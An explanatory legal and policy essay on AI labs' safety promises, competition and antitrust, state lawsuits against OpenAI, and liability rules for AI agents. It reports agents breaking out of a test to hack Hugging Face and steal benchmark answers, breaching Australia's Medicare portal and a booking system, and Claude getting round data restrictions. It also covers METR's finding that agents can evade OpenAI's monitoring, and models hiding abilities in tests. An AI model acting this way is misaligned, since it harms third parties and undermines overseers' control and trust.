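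The April 2025 version replaced the four ratings with two thresholds, "high" and "critical", each of which triggers safeguards. It added reports on whether those safeguards work, and a list of dangers to study further, such as a model that hides its abilities during tests. It also dropped persuasion from the tracked risks. OpenAI said its usage rules and published guidance on model behaviour were a better way to deal with political manipulation.

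The same version let OpenAI loosen its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The announcement is useful because outsiders can check for it, but OpenAI decides whether the other two conditions have been met. The Future of Life Institute also wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the internal group that advises them on safety.

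The institute's index found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it. The retreat could also weaken negligence claims based on industry custom, since a custom of pausing is hard to prove if all four leading American labs have backed away from it.

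### Promises kept and exceeded

The labs have also kept promises, sometimes early. Anthropic's Roadmap set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of getting around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons that would find as much as all the outside hackers it pays to try. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met, but it had written down in advance what would count as success. In August it also published its *Risk Report* (2026), as the new policy required, with a section on how its assessment of its models might be wrong.

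Some disclosures went beyond what the company had promised. That October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which its model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got round restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies, which the company notified. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders have to rely on its judgment that the incidents did little damage.

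Giving outside evaluators inside access is the best remedy so far for that dependence. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. These groups can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

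METR had already used such access to test how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that two researchers spent three weeks on the tests and found several ways for an agent to avoid being monitored. They also learned that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors these runs for its most capable models. No one could have discovered that gap by reading a published safety framework. But these evaluators depend on the companies to invite them and lack the legal authority of a bank examiner.

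Anthropic's most expensive voluntary step was to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). No incident had prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using each new one for research on making AI more capable.

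Anthropic's framework didn't require any of this. In February the company had dropped its promise to pause, but it paused nine months later, which suggests that a framework's text is a poor guide to what a company will do. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases a model, but not when it starts training one. The training delay may also have little effect, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

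OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before Trump signed the accord, Rugaber and colleagues reported. Sam Altman said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". The index's evidence ends in June, so its grades don't reflect any of these decisions.

### Why competition weakens promises

Suppose two competing labs can each hold back a finished model for three months to improve its safeguards. If one lab waits and the other releases, the lab that waits loses $1 billion of business to its competitor. But waiting saves a lab $300 million in expected losses from accidents, and saves the public much more.

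- If the other lab releases, waiting costs $1 billion and saves $300 million.
- If the other lab waits, releasing gains $1 billion and gives up the $300 million.

Each lab therefore does better by releasing, no matter what the other does, though both would be $300 million better off if they both waited. A public promise to wait helps only if breaking it would cost a lab more than $700 million in reputational damage, and a company that can revise its own framework may avoid most of that cost. If courts held each lab liable for enough of the public's losses that waiting saved it more than $1 billion, it would wait even if the other lab did not.

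The companies have mostly made their promises conditional. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support a slowdown, but the Future of Life Institute points out that no company has committed to slow down first. Their proposals depend on competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The proposals do not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide that it had ended.

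A joint promise would solve the problem in the example, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and agreements to hold back products are among those courts distrust most. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, The Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

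The subscribers have to prove an agreement, and executives who separately express similar opinions in public have not necessarily made one. But a plaintiff's lawyer can describe a conditional promise such as "We will slow down if the others do" as an invitation to collude, even though it is a sensible thing for a worried developer to say. Good intentions may not be a defence. An engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, but the US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

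The antitrust risk is much smaller for the promises in the September accord, because companies that all hire auditors are not restricting what they sell. An agreement to delay training would do more for safety but carries a far greater risk of a lawsuit, so labs have a legal incentive to favour joint promises that slow nobody down. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to say what kinds of cooperation on safety are allowed. Until regulators do, a lab that wants to slow down is legally safest deciding alone, but it then has the most to lose to its competitors.

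## How a safety promise can become legally binding

A member of the public generally cannot sue a company just for breaking a public promise, because contract law enforces bargains. When OpenAI pledged computing power to safety research, for example, nobody outside the company gave it anything in return. A broken promise can still matter in court. A jury may take it as evidence that the company was careless, or a judge may decide that the company took on a protective task and had to do it carefully. A state may also sue because the promise misled consumers.

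### Promises and custom as evidence of care

A plaintiff who uses a promise as evidence still has to bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the promise mainly helps to show a breach of the duty of care. Suppose a lab publishes a rule that it tests every model for dangerous knowledge of chemistry, then releases one without testing it. The rule suggests that the lab thought the tests were worthwhile and could afford them. In a 1968 case about a police car that crashed on its way to an emergency, California's Supreme Court held that jurors may consider an organisation's own safety rules when deciding what reasonable care required. The rules don't settle the question, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires. Virginia's courts keep such rules from the jury.

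Florida's complaint against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026, alleges, for example, that the company moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and spent one week on tests that should have taken months. Altman allegedly overruled staff who asked for more time, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. According to Florida, the team responsible later admitted that the process had been "squeezed".

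Even if Florida proves all this, the evidence would help some plaintiffs much more than others. The framework covered catastrophic risks such as weapons and hacking. A family suing over a suicide would have to show that longer testing would have exposed GPT-4o's tendency to agree with despairing users, a flaw the framework did not address.

Other companies' practices can be evidence too. Falling short of industry custom is strong evidence of breach, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, but following it is a much weaker defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so they missed the forecast that led other tugs to take shelter. Only one tug line supplied its boats with radios, so the owners could say that they had followed the usual practice, but Judge Learned Hand still held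 them liable. He reasoned that a good radio was cheap and that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting it.

*The T.J. Hooper* matters for frontier developers because the leading American labs have all weakened their promises to pause. A lab could not escape liability merely by showing that its competitors had done the same. But the radio in that case was cheap and obviously useful, whereas a three-month pause is very expensive and its benefit is uncertain. The case would help a plaintiff more if the lab had failed to take a precaution, such as monitoring a model during tests, that a competitor already took at modest cost.

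*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many labs are already breaching their duty of care. It reasons that American courts judge care by industry standards and reasonable practice, and that the nearest thing to a standard for AI is the voluntary risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The companies' 2023 White House commitments named that framework as a place to develop shared standards. NIST's supplement on generative AI suggests that developers "Devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system whose risks are unacceptable. Many labs appeared to have no such plan, which the paper considers a breach unless they had plans they had not published. It cites the tugboat case to argue that a lab without a plan is not excused because other labs had none either.

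A plaintiff could show NIST's suggestion to a jury, but that would not prove that every lab without a plan is in breach. NIST tells companies to apply its framework as suits their needs and resources, and the plan is one of about 200 suggested actions. Kierans and colleagues reply, fairly, that frontier labs have ample resources and talk openly about the dangers. Causation is the bigger problem. A radio would have given the tugs a forecast that had already sent other boats to shelter, but a plan to halt would have prevented an injury only if the lab had recognised the danger in time and then followed the plan. The argument also applies to fewer labs now that the main American ones have published frameworks. It better fits a company like Z.ai, which still had not published one by mid-2026.

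The same kind of evidence can protect a developer. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary wrongly included an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation in Georgia, where he had to prove at least negligence. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment. She relied partly on evidence that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. Walters had identified no precaution that OpenAI neglected, and showing that the company knew its model sometimes made mistakes was not enough to prove negligence.

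Cason ruled on evidence rather than allegations, but other courts need not follow her. Walters also had an unusually weak case, because the journalist soon realised the summary was false and never published it. A judge would find it harder to reject a claim from a family whose son had died. But a developer facing that family would want to show the jury the tests it had run, and a published framework it had followed would make its account more believable.

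A lab's safety promise can serve as evidence of negligence only after someone is hurt, so nobody can use negligence law to make the lab run the tests it promised.

### Taking on a protective task

The usual statement of negligent undertaking, the rule on protective tasks done carelessly, is in sections 323 and 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of American law that many courts follow. Section 323 covers services to the person who was hurt, and section 324A covers services to one person that protect another. In outline, the plaintiff must prove that:

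- the company undertook a service, paid or unpaid
- it should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect the plaintiff
- it performed the service carelessly, and the plaintiff suffered physical harm as a result
- the carelessness increased the risk, or the harm happened because someone relied on the service

Under section 324A, a plaintiff can replace the last of these with proof that the company had taken over a duty someone else owed the plaintiff.

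A published promise is not always an undertaking. The Restatement leaves open whether someone who makes a promise but never begins to perform it can be liable under section 323. A lab that announced a monitoring programme and never built it might therefore escape liability. A lab that has begun testing or monitoring can argue that it is only checking its own product, not performing a service for anyone. That seems right for most tests before a release, which are part of making a product carefully. The argument is less convincing when a lab scans conversations for threats to other people or offers to alert a teenager's parents.

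Most claims against labs would probably fail because the plaintiff could show neither increased risk nor reliance. Courts apply this requirement differently. In Florida, a truck hit a 14-year-old boy walking in the dark near a street light that had gone out. The state's Supreme Court held in 2003 that the company with the contract to maintain the lights owed him a duty of care. In California, a property developer had agreed to install traffic signals at a dangerous intersection but had not yet done so when a collision there injured the plaintiff. California's Supreme Court rejected that claim in 2000 because the delay had not made the intersection more dangerous.

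The Tumbler Ridge families face the same difficulty as the plaintiff at the intersection. Even if OpenAI screened conversations carelessly, the pupils were in no more danger than if it had never screened them. The pupils also could not have relied on a programme they did not know about. The families' stronger argument, that ChatGPT itself made the danger worse, does not depend on an undertaking.

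Reliance is easier to prove when the company promised something to a particular person. Florida repeats an allegation from a suit over Joshua Enneking's suicide. ChatGPT allegedly told him it would alert the authorities if he described specific and imminent plans to kill himself, but then did not alert them. If he gave those details in the hope of rescue and called nobody else, his family could argue he had relied on the promise. They would also need a judge to treat the chatbot's statement as OpenAI's own, much as the tribunal in *Moffatt* held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

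A parent might have a similar claim. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to a child's and receive alerts, although Florida notes that OpenAI sends these only in "limited situations". A mother who signed up for the alerts and then stopped checking her son's phone has relied on them. But the more clearly OpenAI explains the alerts' limits, the less she can reasonably expect from them.

A person who never relied on a safety promise can sometimes base a claim on someone else's reliance. Suppose the hospital that used an AI agent to schedule operations had skipped its own trials because the developer said it had tested the agent for scheduling errors. Under section 324A, the dead patient's family could base its claim on the hospital's reliance, even though the patient had never heard of the tests. This is probably the most useful form of the rule for people who aren't a lab's customers, because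 businesses do read safety reports before they buy.

Florida's negligence claim is much less specific. The state says OpenAI's duties "were assumed voluntarily" as a condition of selling ChatGPT in Florida. It does not identify a particular protective service in that claim, or anyone who relied on one.

### Misleading consumers about safety

State consumer-protection laws prohibit businesses from deceiving the public. Under Florida's law, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. A state seeking penalties or a court order therefore doesn't have to trace a particular death to a particular advertisement. Its claim also concerns what the company said about the chatbot, not what the chatbot wrote. Because the company made those statements itself, the claim largely avoids Section 230. The First Amendment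 does not protect misleading advertising.

Florida brought four of its ten claims under this law. It objects to OpenAI's assurance that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and to statements that safety is core to the company's mission. It also alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed to test ChatGPT adequately, and that the chatbot deceives people by writing as though it had human feelings. One of the four claims is based on a federal privacy law. In it, Florida alleges that OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The other six claims include negligence, products liability and fraud. Altman is a defendant to all of them except fraud.

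Florida also wants a judgment that OpenAI breached its duty of care to the state's consumers, a request that the privacy group EPIC highlights in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. This is close to the question of whether developers owe the public a duty of care, but the judgment will be difficult to get because Florida must prove the elements of negligence, including causation and damage. It could mostly avoid this by relying on consumer law alone.

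On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. They used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts under its own consumer-protection law. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states say that OpenAI kept up a false appearance of safety, partly through its nonprofit status, its unfulfilled pledge of computing power and the age ratings on its app. Montana also sued under state privacy law, and Iowa added a claim over OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents.

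OpenAI replied that it has safeguards for teenagers and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. According to OpenAI figures reported in Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productivity. These figures help OpenAI show that ChatGPT is useful to most teenagers, but an average can easily hide the few who talk to it for hours.

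California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July incident in which the company's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

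The suit rests on California's unfair competition law and public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares, such as public safety. The same attorney general had cleared OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier in exchange for safety conditions, but he did not base the suit on that agreement. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quoted OpenAI's reply that it takes the problem seriously and has published detailed reports on it. OpenAI also said California was singling it out over a challenge every major lab has identified.

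California's deception claim looks stronger than most of the others because it concerns specific statements about what OpenAI was doing at the time. If OpenAI said it watched its tests constantly but did not, the statement was false. Courts usually treat statements like "safety is core to our mission" as puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on. The slogan about teenagers falls in between, and OpenAI will surely point to the word "helps".

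A broken promise is also hard to treat as a lie. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power misled nobody at the time if the company meant to keep it. Florida alleges that the safety team received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, mostly on its oldest chips, but that does not show what the company intended when it made the pledge. A judge might also doubt that people choosing a chatbot cared how much computing power the safety team had. The states would have a better case if OpenAI had kept advertising the pledge after deciding not to honour it.

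### Investigations by states and the FTC

More suits may follow. On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The states want records on OpenAI's advertising, its treatment of children and old people, and its models' sycophancy. OpenAI said it was cooperating. Such an investigation could give the states internal documents before they have to write a complaint, whereas private plaintiffs usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before they can get them.

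States have pursued other chatbot makers. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template other states could adapt to their own consumer and privacy laws. The same month, 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI do more to stop people from using its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others without their consent.

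The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and what they tell parents about the risks. The inquiry is a study, and the FTC did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law when it opened it. But the companies must describe their safety measures to an agency that can sue them if their public claims are false.

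### The remedies the states want

The states' model is Meta's August 2026 settlement, which ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settled claims by nearly every state. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and to add stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Levy reported that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar protections, because the settlement did not bind other companies. The settlement shows that states acting together can get both money and changes to a product, though it does not prove that Meta broke the law.

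The states demand a similar combination in their October suits against OpenAI (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

| Suit | Money | Court orders |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | Damages, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation | Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, and get parents' consent before collecting young children's data |
| Eight states, October 2026 | Civil penalties and damages | Change how ChatGPT works; some also want limits on self-improving models |
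| California, November 2026 | Civil penalties and any profits from the risky practices | Change OpenAI's business practices and end the alleged danger to the public |

Penalties could become very large if courts count each misleading message separately. At Florida's maximum, 100,000 violations would cost $1 billion. California courts have counted violations this way, and in 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. But penalties go to the state, so people injured by ChatGPT would usually still have to bring their own suits.

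An order to stop misleading consumers is easy for a judge to write, but it may not make anyone safer. OpenAI could obey such an order in Florida's case by rewriting its advertisements and adding warnings, without changing ChatGPT. An order to redesign the chatbot would do more for safety, but it would require a judge to decide how a model should talk to a distressed teenager. That would raise again the free-speech arguments that a claim about advertising avoids.

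Some of the eight states want OpenAI to demonstrate that self-improving models are aligned with human values before it develops them further. No accepted test can demonstrate this, so an order requiring it would amount to a ban. An Iowa-led coalition of 15 states made a narrower demand in a letter announced by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). The coalition told OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show it could run them in a controlled way. A judge could assess that more easily, by checking whether the test environment is sealed and who is watching it.

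A court order requiring OpenAI to use the controls it said it already had, with an outside expert reporting to the court, would probably do the most good for the least intrusion. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that these controls are impractical, because it told the public that it used them.

### Whether enforcement discourages promises

One objection to enforcing safety promises in court is that it punishes labs that tell the public more and teaches their competitors to be vague. Suppose one lab publishes 40 detailed commitments and another publishes a page about its values. After an accident, lawyers can search the 40 commitments for one that the lab missed, and they may well find one. Anthropic, for example, has reported that it finished a round of tests three days late. The page about values contains no specific commitment for lawyers to check.

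The history of privacy policies suggests that the worry is reasonable. The FTC has treated broken privacy promises as deception since the late 1990s, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order by misleading users. Companies kept publishing privacy policies, partly because California has required many of them to do so since 2004. But many policies reserve such broad rights that they are hard to break. Labs already use similar language about safety, as in the non-binding goals of Anthropic's Roadmap.

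The objection is weakest when promises are used as evidence of negligence. The lab with the page of values owes the same duty of care as the lab with 40 commitments, and a plaintiff can show the jury those commitments as evidence of what a careful developer does. After *The T.J. Hooper*, a lab that makes no specific commitments cannot defend itself just by showing that other labs make none either. The lab with the commitments can also use them in its defence if it kept them, as OpenAI did in *Walters* with its work on reducing errors. A jury is unlikely to care much about tests that finished three days late unless the delay was connected to the injury.

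Liability for negligent undertaking can discourage companies from offering safety measures, because a company that never offers to alert parents cannot be liable for alerting them badly. This effect is limited because a plaintiff must show that the undertaking increased the risk of harm or that someone relied on it, and because the company owes only reasonable care, not success. A lab might still conclude that not offering alerts is legally safer. Legislators could remove that incentive by requiring alerts, or by protecting companies from liability if they run them with reasonable care.

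Consumer law requires a company to be truthful, but not to keep every promise forever. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, in February 2026, it published the new policy and gave its reasons. Even if the decision was wrong, it would be difficult to argue that later customers were deceived. A lab that quietly stopped following its policy and left the old text on its website would be in a much worse legal position. Consumer law therefore cannot hold a lab to a promise it has openly withdrawn.

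Courts could reduce the remaining harm by treating statements of fact more strictly than statements of ambition. "We monitor every test run" is a claim about the present, and a lab that publishes it should have to make sure it is true. A lab that writes "We aim to monitor every test run by June" is telling the public that it might fail, and missing the date should not count as deception if the lab was really trying. This distinction would let labs set ambitious goals without much legal risk. But it would also give them a reason to present commitments they could have made as mere goals, and only a law that requires every large developer to publish specific commitments can prevent this.

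## AI agents, catastrophic harm and the case for strict liability

While doing an ordinary task, an AI agent can cause harm that no user wanted. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of hacking skill. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, with its guardrails turned off, on a set of problems called ExploitGym (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Each of the 898 problems is based on a real software flaw, which the model has to turn into a working attack. The model broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers instead of solving the problems.

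A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), the agent was working on a health research task and reached both public and non-public data. The Australian government revealed the breach in September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, also reported possible breaches of three other government systems.

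Agents can also cause harm on a very small scale. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took another person's place.

### What an outsider can prove

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, its first difficulty would be the kind of loss it suffered. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, so the company loses only what it spends on understanding the threat and protecting itself. Tort law currently gives that company no remedy. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some hacking victims sue, but it is mainly about people who break in on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended the model to break in. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts borrow from the Act to create a new duty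 of care for developers.

Hugging Face would then have to prove breach. To do that, it would need to know how OpenAI had sealed off the test, who was monitoring it and what earlier tests had revealed, but OpenAI holds all of those records. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own. A hospital patient or a small shop would know far less than Hugging Face, which is a technology company with its own security staff and logs.

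Foreseeability would be easier to show. According to a research paper published that May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved 120 of the ExploitGym problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had solved 157. OpenAI had helped run those tests, so it could hardly claim surprise that a newer model could break into real systems. It could still argue that its precautions were reasonable.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records, but someone has to explain them to a jury. Many of the people best qualified to do so used to work at the labs, and Ramakrishnan suspects many still own shares. Independent testers also need the labs' permission to study their models, which gives them a reason not to testify against a lab. Even a plaintiff with a good case may therefore face high costs and settle for less than the case is worth.

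### The malfunction doctrine

An old rule helps injured people who cannot find out exactly what went wrong. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. The English court did not make him prove what the warehouse staff had done, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone is careless. Many American states have a similar rule in products liability, the malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed.

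Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a malfunction doctrine for AI within negligence law, where it would also cover models a company uses only in-house. A plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for the plaintiff but would not have to. Under a stronger version of the rule, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

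Judges would have to decide what counts as a malfunction. They could ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, violated clear public expectations of safety, or did something its developer specifically meant it not to do. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify under any of these tests. A chatbot's plausible but mistaken diagnosis would not, so the patient would still need evidence about what the developer did.

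The traditional rule often requires that the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this version would be of little help in AI cases, because control is weak evidence of whether a developer was careless. Hugging Face could meet the requirement more easily than most plaintiffs, since nobody outside OpenAI was using the model. Lior, who has also written on the duty to warn, told Axios that a court could infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the car's data.

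A drawback of the doctrine is that a plaintiff who can win by pointing to the malfunction has less reason to uncover what happened inside the company. That matters because some research suggests that bad publicity deters companies more than damages do. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks it unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits everyone else. Plaintiffs would still have a reason to investigate, because proof of recklessness can bring punitive damages. The early suits against OpenAI support him, since many include detailed allegations that the company rushed its safety tests.

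Judges could adopt the doctrine without waiting for legislators, but it would help a plaintiff only in proving breach. Hugging Face would still need a court to recognise a duty covering its kind of loss, and the family of a user who died would still have to prove causation.

### Treating an AI system as an employee

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong, even if the first person wasn't careless. For example, if a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while working, the driver's employer has to pay. Lior and some other scholars would apply the same rule to AI, so that developers or users would be liable when a system did something that would be a tort if a person did it. This would help the consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent in Ramakrishnan's example, who might otherwise have no claim.

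Ramakrishnan finds several gaps in this approach. An employer is liable only for what employees do within the scope of their work. If someone sends an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation, the fraud probably falls outside that scope. Lawyers could argue either way about the Hugging Face incident, because the model was trying to do well on a test that OpenAI had set but defeated the test's purpose by stealing the answers.

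Employment is also a poor analogy for a developer's relationship to a model that anyone can download, because the model no longer acts for its developer once a stranger is running it. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a charity that gives a young man job training and is not responsible for what he later does while working for someone else.

Deciding when a model has been negligent is harder still. Suppose a chatbot relies on an unreliable database supplied by its developer and tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. A person in the chatbot's position might reasonably have trusted the database, so the chatbot, treated as an employee, was not careless, although the developer was. Courts could compare a model's error rate with that of human experts, but this would stop working if most doctors came to use the same model. Courts would also have no obvious group to compare with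 a household assistant that burns down the house.

The rule could even favour the less effective of two safeguards. A developer might train its model to refuse hacking requests from users who seem malicious, or it might check users' identities and let the model answer those who pass. The identity check might prevent more harm, but if a criminal got past it, the model would look negligent for answering. A developer worried about vicarious liability would therefore have a reason to train the model to refuse instead. Negligence law avoids these problems because liability depends on the developer's own conduct.

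### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, deals with a narrower problem. A company sued over harm from an AI system it developed, modified or used may not defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable. In a California suit over the Hugging Face break-in, it would stop OpenAI from blaming the model, but OpenAI could still argue that it had been careful. The statute expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation and foreseeability and to argue that someone else was partly at fault.

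Strict liability may not change many cases. Ramakrishnan looked for developers that had answered a complaint about a model's dangerous misbehaviour by claiming that no one could have predicted or prevented it, and found none. The developers instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raines' complaint. He thinks a company that admitted releasing a dangerous model it could not control would invite punitive damages.

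### Why damages deter catastrophe poorly

All these rules assume that the developer can pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a new model that creates a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion of harm. If that harm occurred, the developer could pay for at most 5% of it with its own assets.

- Expected harm to the public: 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion
- Expected cost to the developer: 0.1% × $50 billion = $50 million

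The developer could lose everything it has but no more, and its shareholders would normally lose only what they had invested. Suppose a $40 million safeguard would halve the risk. Under strict liability, it would reduce the public's expected losses by $500 million but the developer's by only $25 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

Ramakrishnan points out that a negligence rule can do better here. If the safeguard would convince a jury that the developer had taken reasonable care, the developer would owe nothing even if the disaster happened. Buying it would then save the company the full $50 million, which is more than the safeguard costs. He adds that under a negligence rule, but not under strict liability, a company's lawyers can argue for good safety practices on the grounds that they offer some protection from ruin.

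This advantage is limited. If the same safeguard cost $60 million, the developer would not buy it under either rule, even though the public would gain more than eight times its cost.

A huge damages claim can also make a company more reckless. A developer that has caused a disaster and is awaiting trial may rush out a risky new model, because only an enormous profit could save it and it would have little left to lose from a second disaster.

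Lawsuits could not address every harm AI might cause. Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Your AI Breaks It?*, published in Noema magazine, but observes that nobody could sue over human extinction and that a lesser catastrophe might still leave the courts unable to function. Other harms might be too diffuse for a lawsuit. If AI-made misinformation distorted an election, for instance, no individual voter would have a tort claim.

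### Suing before the harm

A court order that stopped a dangerous project in time would be much better than damages, but private citizens would struggle to get one. Negligence requires an injury, and a risk of one is ordinarily not enough. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people generally cannot recover damages in federal court for a risk of harm that has not come about. They may get an order preventing the harm, but only if the danger to them is sufficiently imminent and substantial.

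Suppose a woman in San Francisco sues an AI lab because she believes its next model will help terrorists make a plague. She would have to prove that the danger was imminent, even though experts disagree about it and the lab holds most of the evidence. If she sued over a public nuisance, she would usually also have to show an injury different in kind from the general public's, and her fear would be the same as everyone else's.

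State attorneys general do not have to show a special injury to bring a public nuisance claim, and California's attorney general brought one against OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. But that case concerns a past event. A judge would find it much harder to halt a project based on a forecast, before it had hurt anyone.

### Weil's remedy

Weil would combine strict liability with punitive damages and compulsory insurance. He thinks courts should treat creating powerful AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting or keeping a tiger, because nobody fully understands these systems or knows how to make them safe.

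Weil argues that negligence law examines too little of what a developer does. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large car. It would likewise ask whether a lab had run the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. In 2024, Anthropic suggested to California's legislators that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices in a way that contributed to it. Weil objected that even the best practices of a new field may not be good enough, and that the responsible choice may then be to wait.

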